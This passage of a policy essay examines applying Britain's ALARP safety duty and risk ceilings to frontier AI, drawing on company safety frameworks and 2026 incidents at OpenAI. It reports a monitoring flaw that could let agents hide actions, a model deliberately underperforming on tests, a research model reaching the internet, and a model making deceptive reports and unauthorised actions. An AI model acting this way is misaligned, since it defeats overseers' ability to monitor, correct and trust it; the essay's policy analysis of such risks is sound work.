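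A duty like this could suit an immature technology. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend starting with high-level principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be safe and secure, under close supervision. Regulators would then move towards specific rules, such as a set protocol for testing dangerous capabilities, as knowledge improves. For high-risk AI in the EU, the European Commission had wanted companies to reduce risks "as far as possible", and the European Parliament preferred "as far as technically feasible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) proposed ALARP as an alternative to both, and argued that it would be easier to apply sensibly because people already understand it and it openly weighs costs.

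### Where the cost test struggles

In the last section's example, two experts' estimates of the chance of an attack differed by a factor of a thousand, and the filters were compulsory on one estimate and optional on the other. Even on the lower estimate, the company had to spend up to £1 million a year to halve the risk, so a safeguard that did this for less was compulsory on both. Supporters of the duty can fairly reply that many safeguards are cheap enough for the disagreement not to matter. But the safeguards that matter most at the frontier, such as long delays or monitoring that uses a fifth more computing power, cost far more than that. For those, HSE would fall back on the precautionary principle, and the result would depend on inspectors' judgement.

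The industry would also write much of its own good practice. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* objected to the Commission's approach because a vague "state of the art" could end up determining how much risk society bears. ALARP has the same weakness if inspectors accept whatever the leading companies do. Even so, requiring every developer to follow recognised good practice would probably raise standards quite a lot, because most companies' policies fall far short of the best parts of their competitors'.

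But companies can't copy a standard that none of them has written. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as that fewer than 1 in 100 attempts to get round them should succeed. Eight of the twelve scored zero on saying what evidence would show that a model is not working against its developer. In those areas an inspector would have no standard to cite, and would have to argue from first principles with the people who built the model.

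Competition is a more manageable problem. Koessler and colleagues worried that companies would excuse their own recklessness by pointing to their competitors'. Anthropic made a version of this argument in its 2025 policy, writing that it might lower its own requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". A duty that applied to every developer selling in Britain would largely remove this excuse, except for models that people can download from abroad.

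Inspectors would know much less than the companies they inspected, as HSE's inspectors sometimes do now. The 2025 paper *Catastrophic Liability* recommends that developers keep thorough documentation. It argues from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity that openness helps overseers and also reduces a responsible company's legal exposure. ALARP's reversed burden of proof would also encourage documentation and openness.

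Outsiders with access can also find problems. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found several vulnerabilities. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), one of them could have let AI agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified this, but an HSE inspector could go back and check the fixes.

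### Attackers and harm that nobody can undo

ALARP developed around accidental failures, whereas many of the worst AI scenarios involve someone trying to cause harm. The law doesn't seem to exclude deliberate harm. HSE says that employers who use AI should control the risks, including cyber security threats, so far as is reasonably practicable.

The arithmetic is harder to adapt. A valve that stops 90 per cent of leaks reduces leaks by 90 per cent, but a filter that catches 90 per cent of the ways to ask a dangerous question might hardly reduce the number of successful attackers, because each can keep rephrasing the question. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer) gives an extreme case from cybersecurity, in which defending 99 per cent of the possible routes can mean stopping only 1 per cent of attacks. A developer that judged a filter by the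 share of test questions it blocked could therefore greatly overstate its benefit.

HSE's practice contains a partial answer. Its rules are to assume that an event will happen when nobody can estimate the likelihood, and to remove hazards rather than guard them. These rules favour measures that limit what a successful attacker would gain, such as keeping dangerous biology out of the training data, over filters that attackers can test repeatedly.

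Irreversible harm is the most serious difficulty, and the best reason to want a ceiling as well as a duty. British safety standards have often improved because of disasters, as offshore rules did after Piper Alpha. Stelling and colleagues point out that some AI harms could be global or permanent, which would leave no chance to learn from them. Compensation can't solve this problem either. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model state law that would make developers pay for catastrophic harm without victims having to prove negligence or a defect. This would give a developer a reason to go beyond ALARP, since it would also pay for harm that its reasonable precautions failed to prevent. But a company can't be deterred by a bill larger than everything it owns, and a million deaths, at the value used for British safety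 decisions, would cost more than the $1.25 trillion valuation at which OpenAI has been raising money.

### Stop lines without a probability

Developers already use capability thresholds, which could replace an agreed ceiling. A law could forbid a company to go further with a model above a threshold until a regulator had accepted its safety case. Inspectors could check test results more easily than a probability of catastrophe. But a model may be able to do more than it does in a test. Collman and colleagues add that a capable model might deliberately underperform, so the tests could fail when they matter most.

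Companies can also change their own thresholds, and their commitments to stop are weak. Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 50 per cent for its commitment to halt development if safeguards fall short. Meta's commitment applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it could cease to apply if a competitor had an equally dangerous model. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily" shut a system down. A statutory threshold would at least take these choices away from the company.

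Another approach is to name the outcomes that nobody may cause. In the policies that Stelling and colleagues reviewed, xAI named more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, and Meta listed catastrophic outcomes that it would strive to prevent. Google DeepMind attached no such criteria to its thresholds for misaligned models, which it called exploratory. A named outcome identifies the harm to prevent, but it can't work as a ceiling without a limit on its probability, because almost any powerful model has some chance of contributing to 100 deaths.

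HSE avoided that problem when it refused to consider licensing a Chernobyl-type reactor, because it objected to a feature of the design. One possible equivalent for AI is to require developers to train frontier models without live internet access, which OpenAI now believes is the responsible approach. An inspector could check that condition without estimating anything. Such conditions only cover dangers that somebody has already recognised.

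Parliament could also decide that a kind of model is too dangerous, as governments have done with certain chemicals. ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed a British licensing system in which developers would need shutdown procedures for systems that pose "unacceptable levels of risk". Data centres above a certain computing power would need a licence too. Settling who decides would help a good deal, but the licensing authority would still have to work out what "unacceptable" means.

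### Proposals for a number

Koessler and colleagues compared risk thresholds with capability thresholds. A risk threshold is more principled because it directly limits how much harm is acceptable, but it is much harder to apply because nobody can estimate the risk reliably. They recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to set capability thresholds, and base decisions mostly on the capability thresholds. They thought regulators were the most legitimate people to set the limits, and that risk thresholds should be used more directly if estimates improved. Crossing a threshold could trigger an automatic ban, or it could oblige a company to bring in outside testers or ask a regulator for permission.

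*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a procedure, and comes closer to a working ceiling than any other proposal here. A developer first states its risk tolerance, ideally as a probability multiplied by a severity. Experts then break a disaster into steps and judge which tasks a model would have to perform to make the disaster noticeably more likely. The model is tested on those tasks, and each result has a matching standard of safeguards. If the developer can't meet the standard, it must pause development.

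| Source | Event | Limit per year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE's extended line | 1,000 deaths | 1 in 100,000 | Drawn for hazardous installations |
| Koessler and colleagues | 1,000 deaths | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 billion | Range of limits they report |
| Buhl and colleagues | At least 1,000 deaths | 1 in 10 million | Illustration |
| HSE's extended line | 1 million deaths | 1 in 100 million | Arithmetic only |
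| Campos and colleagues | A language model enables damage to critical infrastructure | 1 in 10 | Illustration |

The loosest limit for 1,000 deaths is a million times the strictest. The example from Campos and colleagues concerns a vaguer and probably smaller harm, but it is still lax, because an event with a 10 per cent chance of happening each year is more likely than not to happen within seven years.

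The extended HSE line has the opposite problem. In the last section's example, even the more optimistic expert put the chance of a million deaths at 1 in 10 million a year, ten times the line's limit of 1 in 100 million. Nobody has the evidence to show that a model is below that limit. A regulator that enforced the line would in effect ban any model that could plausibly contribute to such an attack, and Parliament should make a decision like that openly.

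A limit borrowed from another industry can also be badly wrong for AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* compares AI with nuclear power, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable. That figure limits the risk to one person near a plant. If one model put everybody in the world at that risk, the expected toll would be 800,000 deaths a year. The paper also cites the aviation standard of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, which permits more accidents as flying increases. Anyone setting a limit for AI has to say whether it applies to each model, each company or the whole industry. Campos and colleagues want it to cover the total risk from AI systems, so somebody would have to divide it among competing developers.

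Collman and colleagues think that developers should publish numbers anyway. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of disaster from advanced AI, though the views are their own. They reviewed the policies of five companies from 2023 to early 2025 and found that none stated how much risk it would accept after safeguards, or how it would estimate that risk. The policies guard against a list of known dangers, which they think implies unjustified confidence that any danger left off the list is small. Anthropic, for instance, left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. They say that an oil company, by contrast, assumes it has missed some dangers and has procedures for finding them.

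The documents support their criticism of the gaps well. They also predict that an honest estimate would show the companies to be reckless, but this is unproven and follows partly from their belief that superintelligent AI would probably end in disaster. A published number could also be falsely reassuring, though they reply that outsiders could then attack it, much as a prosecutor can attack a company's ALARP argument. They would also halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits. That test is laxer than HSE's cost test, which is biased towards safety, but it applies to the whole activity, and without a ceiling the duty has no such test.

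### The stops of 2026

OpenAI paused work several times in 2026 without any legal ceiling. It paused training in August after the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 September, another research model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. It then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October after cutting off internet access and having its own agents attack the new defences. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that OpenAI has also built a control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

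OpenAI announced on 28 September that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had made deceptive reports and taken unauthorised actions in tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was "a trade-off" (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026). According to Mint, the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the danger of unauthorised actions. Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, days before Anthropic's stock-market debut (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

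These stops are useful evidence of what is practicable. OpenAI interrupted its most valuable work for 11 days and gave up a planned release, and investors were still willing to discuss valuing it at over a trillion dollars. A developer that later told a British court that a two-week pause was grossly disproportionate would have to explain how OpenAI managed to stop for 11 days.

They are weaker evidence that voluntary limits will hold. The training pauses came after incidents had already happened. A model that misreports its own work is also a bad product, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI hasn't published a measurable version of the standard that the model failed, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether GPT-6.2 met it. The public also hears much more about the times a company stopped than about the times it considered stopping and carried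 on.

Each time, OpenAI resumed once it had better safeguards or a better model. An ALARP duty would require much the same, and might have required the 35-second control before September. A ceiling matters when a company has run out of reasonable safeguards and the model is still too dangerous. OpenAI disclosed nothing in 2026 that shows what it would do in that situation.
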